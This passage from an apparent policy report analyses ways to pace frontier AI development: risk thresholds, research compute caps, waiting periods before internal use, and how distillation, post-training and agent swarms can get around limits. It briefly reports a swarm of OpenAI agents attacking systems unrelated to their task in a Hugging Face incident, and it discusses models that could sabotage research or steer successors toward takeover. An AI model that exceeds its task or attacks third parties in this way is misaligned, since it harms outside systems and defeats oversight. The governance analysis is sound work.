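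### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

All the thresholds so far concern what a model can do. A risk threshold instead concerns how much harm the model is likely to cause, given its safeguards, who has access to it and what attackers could do without it. For example, aviation regulators want a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and they let the manufacturer decide how to achieve that.

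Suppose, hypothetically, that ten groups a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and that a model would raise each group's chance to 0.5%. The model adds 10 × 0.4%, or about 4 percentage points, to the yearly chance of an attack. Safeguards that keep 95% of the groups from getting help reduce the addition to about 0.2 points. Whether the model exceeds a capability threshold doesn't depend on the safeguards, because they don't change its underlying ability. The model would exceed a risk threshold of 0.1 points a year with or without these safeguards, but better ones could bring the added risk below that threshold.

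Risk is a more sensible basis for a pause than dangerous abilities alone. A risk threshold rewards developers for making models safer and lets governments compare quite different dangers on one scale. It also gives a pause a natural end, since work could resume once the safeguards were good enough.

This calculation depends on how many groups would try to make a biological weapon, which nobody knows. Airliners, by contrast, have decades of flight records. If one group a year tried instead of ten, the model with safeguards would add 0.02 points and pass easily. If a hundred tried, it would add 2 points and exceed the limit twentyfold. A company eager to release its model could choose the lower number in good faith. Two rival governments would have even less reason to accept each other's figures, and a pause requires them to agree on whether someone has exceeded the limit.

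In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggested that governments or companies use risk estimates to decide where to set capability thresholds, and then rely mostly on those thresholds for decisions about particular models. That seems the better arrangement for a pause. The guesses about attackers would be made once, in public, where others could challenge them, and a developer could not get past the limit by offering a new guess each time.

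Risk thresholds for single models also miss the combined risk from many models. If twenty companies each release a model that adds 0.08 points a year, every model passes a limit of 0.1, but together they could add about 1.6 points. Another problem arises when a company counts only the risk its own model adds to what is already on the market. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Each release can then make the next one look more acceptable. A limit on risk would have to cover all developers combined, and someone would have to set each developer's share.

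## Limits on using AI to build the next AI

Limits on a model's capability or risk only work if someone can measure that capability or risk well. Governments could instead restrict how companies do research, for example by limiting how much compute they use for it or which AI models may help. An inspector can check a company's compute use or a model's age without knowing exactly how capable the model is.

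These rules aim to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors that then do the same. Dario Amodei describes this as a spectrum in an essay quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). For years, companies have used models to speed up calculations on their chips and write code for filtering data. At the far end of the spectrum, future models might build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. AI cannot yet do this, but Amodei thinks it may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try.

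### How much AI already speeds up the research

Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark results for released and unreleased models, and data on training compute and staffing. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

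The factor of two is very uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the gain on open-ended work may be smaller. The team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

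The acceleration is harder to see from outside. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument fails once unreleased models are included. Epoch AI's benchmarking had shown no recent speed-up by August. Both findings could be correct, since one company can accelerate while the industry as a whole does not, and its unreleased models may be ahead of those outsiders test.

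Tests of individual research tasks give more striking results. IFP cites an open-ended AI safety project in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers given a similar five to seven days achieved 23%. But faster work on one task doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. IFP says even full automation might only keep the current trend going. Developers might run short of data, or gains in fields with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work.

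Research also needs compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how the two inputs combine:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. AI would have to multiply effective labour by about 3.5 to double the rate of progress through labour alone. A company that doubles both inputs doubles its rate of progress, since 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2.

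Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong reason to give them more chips. Some of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI would then come from the extra compute, and AI's share would fall below half. The exponents are assumptions, although Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this particular equation. If the argument is right, a cap on research compute would slow progress more than METR's figures suggest, and a restriction on which models companies may use for research would slow it less.

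AI is very probably speeding up research at Anthropic, though the speedup could be anywhere from slight to close to threefold. The evidence that the whole industry has accelerated is weaker.

### Limits on research compute

The AI Futures Project proposed the complete stop in August as a temporary measure that the US government could impose with almost no preparation. The group's proposed minimum shares of compute, 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, would then replace it.

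The customers' share would have loopholes. A company could have another firm use the company's models to generate training data, count that use as serving a customer, and then buy the data back. It could also train on records of what customers did. The AI Futures Project would forbid both.

In November, two members of the group proposed a more direct rule, a cap on capability research at a share such as 15% of a company's compute (Larsen and Dean, 2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*). Their example company starts with 64% in capability research, so the cap would cut its capability compute by about three quarters. If labour stayed the same, Tadepalli's formula implies that progress would slow to (15/64)^0.45, or 52%, of its former speed. The slowdown would be greater if AI did much of the labour, because running those models also counts as capability compute.

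Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid AI-driven progress, by about a year. They think that delay is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a more durable policy.

A percentage cap also loosens as companies buy more chips. If the example company quadrupled its total compute, 15% of the new total would equal 60% of the old one, almost as much as it spent on capability research before the cap. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) suggests a fixed amount instead, such as 10% of what a company spends on compute at the end of 2026. A company could then grow without expanding its capability research.

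Governments might be able to increase safety research without slowing capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking the extra safety compute from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate but makes customers wait longer for better models.

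In Gan's baseline, if development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety early on reduces that chance to 51%. A 25% chance falls to 14%. The best tested rule that also cuts capability research lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point. If Gan's assumptions held, this result would seriously weaken the case for slowing research, but nobody has measured how much a given amount of compute improves safety. If safety research depends more on time, such as the time people need to understand a new AI model, slowing capability research would help more than Gan's figures suggest.

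### Thresholds on activities and a ceiling on risk

IFP's version of pacing would set thresholds only for the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks. A company could move staff and compute from that research to serving customers, building new applications, or working on model safety and society's defences.

IFP worries that automated research could make dangers arrive sooner and reduce human oversight. It doesn't want a jump like that of the Mythos models to happen every day, and it wants policies that do not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies.

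IFP leaves open whether the rules should cover research above a certain speed or research on particular abilities. A speed threshold would require an estimate of how fast a company would have progressed without AI. If the threshold were a doubling of the research rate, METR's estimate for Anthropic would fall almost exactly on it, and the choice of statistical method could determine whether the rules applied to the company.

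Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already passed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Even people with unusually good access can therefore find it hard to tell when a company has crossed such a threshold.

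In August, the AI Futures Project's preferred system was a cap on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a limit such as 1% a month. The group arrived at 1% by supposing that there would be three companies at the frontier and that regulation could reduce the total risk from 75% to around 40%. If each company ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%.

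However, a monthly ceiling on risk does not limit the total risk. If slower research stretched the dangerous period to 30 months, three companies at the ceiling would create a combined risk of about 60%. The ceiling would have to fall as the expected period grew, unless the extra time made each month safer.

The group acknowledged that risk assessment needs more preparation than its other options. By late November, Westover was arguing on the group's blog that governments should not rely on risk assessment yet. Nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, and assessors would be under great pressure to approve models. A rule that only blocks dangerous models might also act too late, since thieves could steal the methods for building such a model before the company built it. Westover would start with simpler measures, such as barring the use of models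 less than six months old in AI research. That order makes sense because a crude restriction can begin while assessors are still learning to estimate the risk.

### Waiting periods

Under a waiting period, a company may train a new model but may not use it to improve later models until a set time has passed. The AI Futures Project's best guess in August was that, for this work, companies should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay the point at which models are capable enough to sabotage research or shape their successors to share their aims. The public would probably also get access to a model before the company used it to build the next one, so society would have more time to react. People who doubt that AI can speed up research much should expect the rule to slow progress very little.

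Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a shorter wait on 30 November as one of five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them, and they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a frontier model each time they began to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
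- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block both releases and internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors would have employee-like access inside each company.
- **A speed limit.** A significantly more capable model could not help improve later frontier models for a period of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen.
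- **Pacing the frontier.** Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the federal rules would be a minimum and that states could go further in most areas.

Anthropic is trying such a limit on its own. Whenever it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to improve its successors. Parekh notes that staff may use the model for safety and security work in the meantime. The company may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

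If each model generation takes 120 days and all progress stops during the wait, a wait of w days lengthens the cycle to 120 + w days and slows progress by w / (120 + w). The last column shows the same calculation for a company that has sped up to one generation every 30 days.

| Wait | Length of a 120-day cycle with the wait | Slowdown | Slowdown if a generation takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 134 days | 10% | 32% |
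| 60 days | 180 days | 33% | 67% |
| 90 days | 210 days | 43% | 75% |
| 270 days | 390 days | 69% | 90% |

A fixed wait therefore matters more as research gets faster. However quickly AI works, a 90-day wait that stopped all progress would allow at most four generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow at most 26. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which limits the speed of a nuclear reaction.

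The real slowdown would be much smaller, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 10% faster. During a 14-day wait, the company still completes about 12.7 days' worth of the work it would have done with the new model, so it loses 1.3 days, which slows a 120-day cycle by about 1%. With a 90-day wait, it loses about eight days, a slowdown of about 6%. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company loses 7 days in the shorter wait and 45 in the longer one, for slowdowns of about 6% and 27%.

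Companies can also plan around a waiting period. They can use the time to test the new model's safety and prepare it for customers, and postpone the research that would benefit most from the model.

Small delays can add up over several generations of AI models, since each model arrives later and so starts helping to build the next one later. Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

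Lifland reports median delays for two earlier milestones:

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Both analyses rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their similar results are not independent confirmation. Still, the results suggest that waiting periods of this length would fall well short of Amodei's hopes. Gould and Bostock quote an earlier essay in which Amodei argued that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

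In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI, and no progress happens during the waits, the company would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström thinks six generations may well be an overestimate, and that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

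Amodei calls the trial a "first small step". Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes the reasoning that even a short delay prevents a new model from immediately improving the next one and gives human researchers more time to study it. Reece, a software developer, thinks this would effectively limit the recursive part of the process.

Häggström's criticism of the trial as a way to gain time is fair, and the 37 days in Gould and Bostock's simulation are less than half of his 84. The trial may be more useful as practice, because Anthropic will have to separate capability research from its other work and keep a popular new tool away from researchers who want it. But two weeks may be too short to learn much about the model, since OpenAI took nearly that long to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang,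 2026) proposes starting with ten days and possibly increasing the wait to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to appear, such as those that arise when many copies work together.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a compute cap to slow research immediately and a long deployment lag to have more of its effect later. They slightly prefer caps, but would combine the two if that were politically feasible.

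### Which models have to wait

A waiting period also requires a definition of capability. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone has to decide how to measure capability, what baseline to use, and how large a gain counts as significant.

At 14 points a year, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 4.6 points in a 120-day generation. A single model's score can be uncertain by 2.5 points either way, as o1-mini's was. If two successive models had independent errors of that size, the new model's true lead could be anywhere from about 1 to 8 points. A rule that required a wait after a gain of 4 points could easily require one when the true gain was smaller, or fail to require one when it was larger.

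The baseline matters because companies can improve models in small steps. Suppose the threshold is 5 points and a company makes five models, each 2 points better than the last. If the company compares each model with its immediate predecessor, none has to wait. annawang would instead compare each with the last model that completed a wait, so the third model, which is 6 points ahead, would cross the threshold. The company would start the waiting period by giving an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the exact weights. It would face a penalty if it wrongly claimed that a model was exempt.

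An overall score might still miss the models that matter most, such as one that is no better than the old model on average but much better at designing experiments. The rule should therefore include a separate test of AI research ability, even though that is harder to measure than coding.

The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule avoids most of this, because people can agree on a date more easily than on a capability score. But companies keep training models after they first finish them. If further training does not restart the nine-month period, a company could take a nine-month-old base model, improve it with the latest reinforcement learning and use it the same day. If any change restarts the period, the company would lose the use of its research model for nine months whenever it corrected a flaw. A practical rule might allow small corrections, but then someone would have to decide whether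 a correction had made the model significantly more capable.

The rule must also specify whose research it covers. If a company sells a new model during the wait, a rival developer could use it for AI research while the company that built it could not. elifland and romeo distinguish lags on internal use alone from "uniform" lags that also cover outside customers. A uniform lag would prevent this, but the company would have to find out what its customers were using the model for.

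### Which work counts as capability research

Anthropic's trial restricts work "aimed at" improving future models, so whether research is restricted depends on its purpose. Larsen and Dean classify research by its effects instead, counting compute as capability compute if the work improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety.

Suppose a team builds a program that detects when a coding agent cheats on its tests. Staff can use it to monitor the agent, which is safety work. They can also use it during reinforcement learning to stop rewarding attempts that cheated, which may help the next model write better code. If the rules classified research by its purpose, the team could use a new model for the project during the 14 days if it wanted the program for monitoring. Under Larsen and Dean's definition, the project would count towards the 15% cap.

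Companies could easily satisfy a test of purpose, because almost any work on reliability has a plausible safety aim. A test of effects is harder to evade but could discourage useful safety research, because projects like the cheating detector would have to compete with pure capability research for the same 15% of compute. A company under commercial pressure might cut the safety projects first. Larsen and Dean admit they have no precise definition, but they think the exact line matters little as long as companies cannot use exempt compute for work with large capability benefits.

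The AI Futures Project's August plan relies on publication instead of either test. It would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if all of it advanced capabilities. Companies would publish their results and most of their code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. If this produced useful safety research without too much capability progress, the government would raise the share to 25%.

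Companies may keep their best methods out of published research because competitors will read it. Safety teams would then study systems that differ from the ones the companies use.

In Gan's model, committing to a fixed safety share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be has little downside, unless that research also advances capability.

A waiting period could avoid the distinction by barring the new model from all AI research except tests of the model itself. The AI Futures Project would accept this if exemptions proved too complicated or too easy to exploit. Safety teams would lose little from a 14-day wait, but during a nine-month wait they would have to study and monitor the newest models using much older ones. A long wait therefore strengthens the case for exemptions, but it also gives companies more reason to abuse them.

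## Where blocked research effort would go

Each of these limits leaves some research legal, and people whose projects they stop will turn to that research first. Displacement is this movement of money, staff and compute from restricted to unrestricted research. A pause can still work if the displaced effort goes into cheaper customer-service software, for example, but it fails if that effort produces the dangerous ability without the large training run or whatever else the rule prohibits.

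The most likely ways around a limit are better algorithms, more post-training, and large groups of AI agents. All three weaken a limit on training compute. A limit on test scores should account for better algorithms and post-training, since both raise scores, but it may not account for what many copies of a model can do together.

### Better algorithms under a fixed limit

Researchers measure an efficiency gain by asking how much compute the older method would have needed for the same result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses this definition:

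effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. After two years, or three halvings, a developer needs only an eighth of the original compute. With a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP, the developer could then train a model as good as one that would have taken 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the limit began. To keep capability where it was, governments would have to lower the limit to 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP.

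Several well-known estimates are close to that rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Epoch AI's eight-month halving time alongside Amodei's guess of about four times a year and a figure of about three times a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The agreement is weaker than it looks because the last figure concerns running models, not training them. *The Price of Progress* calculates it from the falling price of reaching a benchmark score with open-weight models, after dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware.

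Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, which drafted the treaty, tracks the least compute any model has used to reach each score on a public index. The median across scores is 16× a year, and a subjective weighting gives 60×.

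| Estimate | Gain per year | Effective compute after two years | Limit that would offset it, starting from 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 2× | 4× | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Eight-month halving | 2.8× | 8× | 1.25 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 100× | 10^22 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 256× | 3.9 × 10^21 |
| MIRI, weighted | 60× | 3,600× | 2.8 × 10^20 |

Developers would make up the hundredfold difference between the draft treaty's ceiling and California's threshold in about four and a half years at the eight-month rate, two years at Epoch AI's best guess, and just over one year at MIRI's highest figure.

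The data behind these estimates are poor. Companies rarely disclose training compute, and benchmarks saturate too quickly to show long trends. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of Epoch AI's estimates, because Epoch's method assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. A comparison of two models is easier to interpret. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. A limit set in 2020 at GPT-3's training compute would have allowed gpt-oss-20b five years later.

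However, a worldwide limit in 2020 would also have prevented the larger models that OpenAI built in between. This matters because much of the measured progress seems to come from better data, including text written by stronger models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Under a limit set well below today's frontier, developers could distil existing models and quickly recover most of the lost capability. Going further would be slower because they would have no stronger model to learn from.

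A compute limit might also slow efficiency gains directly if those gains depend on the size of the training run. Epoch AI discusses experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ideas that help more as training runs get larger, and a cap on the size of runs would stop those gains. The experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the treaty's ceiling, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds for frontier models. Even at the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimate for 10^23 FLOP, with efficiency multiplying by about 2.2 each year, developers could have five times the effective compute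 after two years.

A fixed compute limit would therefore delay more capable AI, but probably by only a few years, unless governments kept lowering the limit or also restricted efficiency research, as the draft treaty does.

### Chinese developers under export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese developers have worked for four years under something like a compute limit. If such limits push research effort into efficiency, the effect should be visible in their work.

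Chinese models have kept improving. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) concluded that the controls had greatly slowed China's chip industry but had not seriously slowed improvement in the quality of its models. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. General benchmarks cannot settle a claim about cyber capabilities, but the gap was clearly small. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

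People disagree about whether the controls caused the efficiency. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that hardware constraints forced Chinese developers to find cheaper methods. It also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. Model developers may respond quite differently from chip companies.

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rejects this argument. American companies with plenty of chips also keep making their models more efficient, so a chip shortage isn't needed to explain efficiency gains in China. Scarce compute may encourage developers to save it, but it also limits the experiments they can run to find savings. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, named the ban on advanced chips as the company's main problem, ahead of money.

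DeepSeek's cost figure doesn't settle the matter either. The company reported 2.788 million chip-hours for V3, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. As Allen pointed out in testimony to a House committee, this covered only the final pretraining run, not the hundreds of experiments from which DeepSeek had learned how to do that run.

The best direct evidence of displacement comes from Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They found that after the 2022 controls, the number of AI papers from China on topics such as compressing models, more efficient fine-tuning and running models on small devices rose relative to the number from the United States. They also studied GitHub, where developers share code, in the weeks around four American policy events. After these events, weekly copies per language-model project rose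 by 0.143 among China-associated developers and by 0.012 among US-associated developers.

Both results fit the idea that restrictions redirect research, but neither proves it. The paper counts are absolute numbers, not shares, and China's output of AI papers was growing quickly anyway, so efficiency papers could have increased even if researchers' preferences hadn't changed. The GitHub data don't record where developers live, so Jin and colleagues inferred it from the time of day, which can put people from other countries in the wrong group. One of the four events was the CHIPS and Science Act, which is mainly a subsidy law and did not itself cut off China's supply.

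A simpler explanation for the seven-month lag doesn't require Chinese developers to be more inventive than their rivals. Suppose their methods are equally good but they have a tenth of the compute. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and the compute in frontier training runs grows fivefold, as it roughly did from 2020 to 2024, effective compute at the frontier grows 50-fold a year. Chinese developers would then be ln 10 / ln 50 = 0.59 years behind, or seven months. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, they should be about ten months behind, so something else must have closed part of the gap.

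Blocked research effort would probably go into distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a laboratory might overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Inventing better methods doesn't favour poorer laboratories, since richer ones can test more ideas and pay more for staff. Copying published ideas helps both sides, but distillation helps the weaker side much more and might reduce the compute it needs several-fold, although probably not tenfold. Distillation also takes surprisingly little text. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and the Chinese developer MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

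This route began to get harder in November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their defences against distillation, and a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because distillation had become harder. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost its overseas compute. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reported that Tencent had also announced a delay to its next model.

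Both companies shifted their effort to substitutes within weeks. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. Moonshot reportedly began distilling Google's and Meta's models instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). It is too early to know how much of the lost progress these substitutes will recover.

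The controls differ from a pause in ways that skew the evidence in opposite directions. Chinese developers could smuggle chips, rent them abroad and learn from American models, so their record probably overstates how well developers would do under a limit that bound everyone. But no rule stopped them from training the largest model they could, and they were trying to catch up with rivals who had already shown what was possible. The Chinese case is good evidence that developers can get around a limit on one country, but much weaker evidence about a limit on all countries.

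### More work after pretraining

A developer who can't pretrain a larger model can use reinforcement learning to train the existing one to reason better. This training strengthens behaviors that lead to correct answers, such as breaking a problem into parts, noticing mistakes and trying a different approach. These behaviors also make longer chains of reasoning more useful, so it becomes worthwhile to use more compute on each answer.

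Post-training and reasoning can produce large gains. Ruiloba Portilla notes that an ordinary model would have needed about ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar size on three science and mathematics tests. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Kaplan's comparison of models with equal loss showed the same thing. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and reasoning. If governments had frozen pretraining in 2023, most of that progress would have remained legal.

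A rule can close part of this route by counting post-training compute towards the limit. Reinforcement learning at the frontier now takes a lot of compute. Ord (2025) writes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it built Grok 4, or around 10^26 FLOP. The extra training did not seem to improve the model much, which Ord thinks may reflect how inefficient the method is at that scale. A company near a limit on total training compute could not add that much reinforcement learning.

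Measures of training compute exclude inference compute, which a model uses to answer after it has been trained. Ord reports that using ten times as much inference compute on a task improves performance about as much as using three to ten times as much pretraining compute. The gains often level off once inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude.

Ruiloba Portilla examined the same tradeoff in reverse, asking how much inference makes up for less training. To reach 70% on a graduate-level science test, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many tokens, although Ruiloba Portilla's own summary gives a figure of about 25 times as much inference for a tenfold cut in training. Both figures fall within an earlier estimate of 10 to 100 times.

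On the higher estimate, a limit that cut training compute tenfold would make each answer of the old quality cost 25 times as much, which is a real obstacle for a company with a billion users. But the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of between 27 and 73 a year, depending on how the data are averaged. At that rate, the increase would be offset in nine to 12 months. The rate might not continue, because some of the fall came from better training. Hardware is also helping to lower the cost. The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*.

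Performance levelled off as models used more tokens in every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined. This counts against the worry that someone could run a model trained with 10^24 FLOP long enough to match one trained with 10^27. But on most of the tests, newer models could use more tokens before they stopped improving.

A developer under a training limit could probably recover routine abilities by having its models reason for longer, but would have more trouble with long and difficult projects such as AI research. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released together, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On a hard test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional reasoning token. On an easier test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more.

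Dependence on inference also changes the danger. Ord points out that if a model needs 100 times as much compute per task, an owner whose chips could have run a million copies can run only 10,000. The model would spread through the economy more slowly, and thieves would gain less by stealing it because they would still have to pay to run it. But a person who wants help with one weapon, or a company that wants one breakthrough in AI research, needs far fewer than 10,000 copies.

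### Many agents on one task

Ten thousand is also roughly the number of agents that found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that they took 88 hours, which is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work for a single agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the agents began with a valuable hint, but they still completed a computer-checked proof that mathematicians had failed to find for decades.

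The result shows what a company can get from a very large amount of inference, but it does not show that many agents do better than one agent with the same total compute, because a single agent might also have made progress with 100 years of reasoning.

Kim and colleagues (2025) tested that question in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using models from three companies and giving every arrangement the same tools and the same budget of tokens. There were 180 configurations in all, and the results depended heavily on the task:

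- On financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent.
- On web research, agents that communicated directly with one another did 9.2% better, while a coordinator made almost no difference.
- On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%.

Teams of agents spent part of their budget on messages, which left less for the work. They also tended to stop helping, or did harm, once a single agent could already solve about 45% of the tasks. Agents working separately and unchecked multiplied errors by a factor of 17, compared with about four under a coordinator.

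With equal compute, a group of agents can do more than one agent when people or software can divide the problem and check the pieces, as with a mathematical proof. Much AI research can be divided this way, since a company can test hundreds of small changes to a training method at once. Deciding which results to believe and what to try next is harder to divide. According to a report by Phil Trammell, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the progress of millions of automated researchers may similarly depend on how well their work can be split up, coordinated and recombined.

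These limits may loosen. Many current teams consist of ordinary models with elaborate instructions, so Kim and colleagues' results describe teams with little training in working together. Epoch AI expects developers to give future agents that training.

Cooperation among agents can also produce behaviour that nobody wanted. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked systems unrelated to its task, and some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

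Tests of a single model would often miss what a group can do. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and software can recognise a correct solution. If an evaluator gives the agent ten attempts, it will score zero about 99% of the time. If 10,000 agents each try once, independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%.

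Real copies of a model share blind spots, so they are not independent. More copies of GPT-5 would not have helped with the tasks near its time horizon that it always failed. Running more copies also helps much less when nobody can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. But the example describes mathematics and hacking fairly well, since a checker can verify a proof and an intruder knows whether the attack worked.

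A rule based on test scores would therefore have to specify how many agents take part, how they communicate and how much compute they share. No regulator could realistically repeat an 880,000-hour run for every new model. It could test groups of one, ten and 100 and project the trend, although the projection would be rough. A formula Kim and colleagues fitted to features of their tasks and teams explained only about half of the variation in performance. A simpler rule would limit how much inference compute a company may use on one research project. Companies could try to evade the limit by splitting projects, but nobody would have to predict what a group of agents might achieve.

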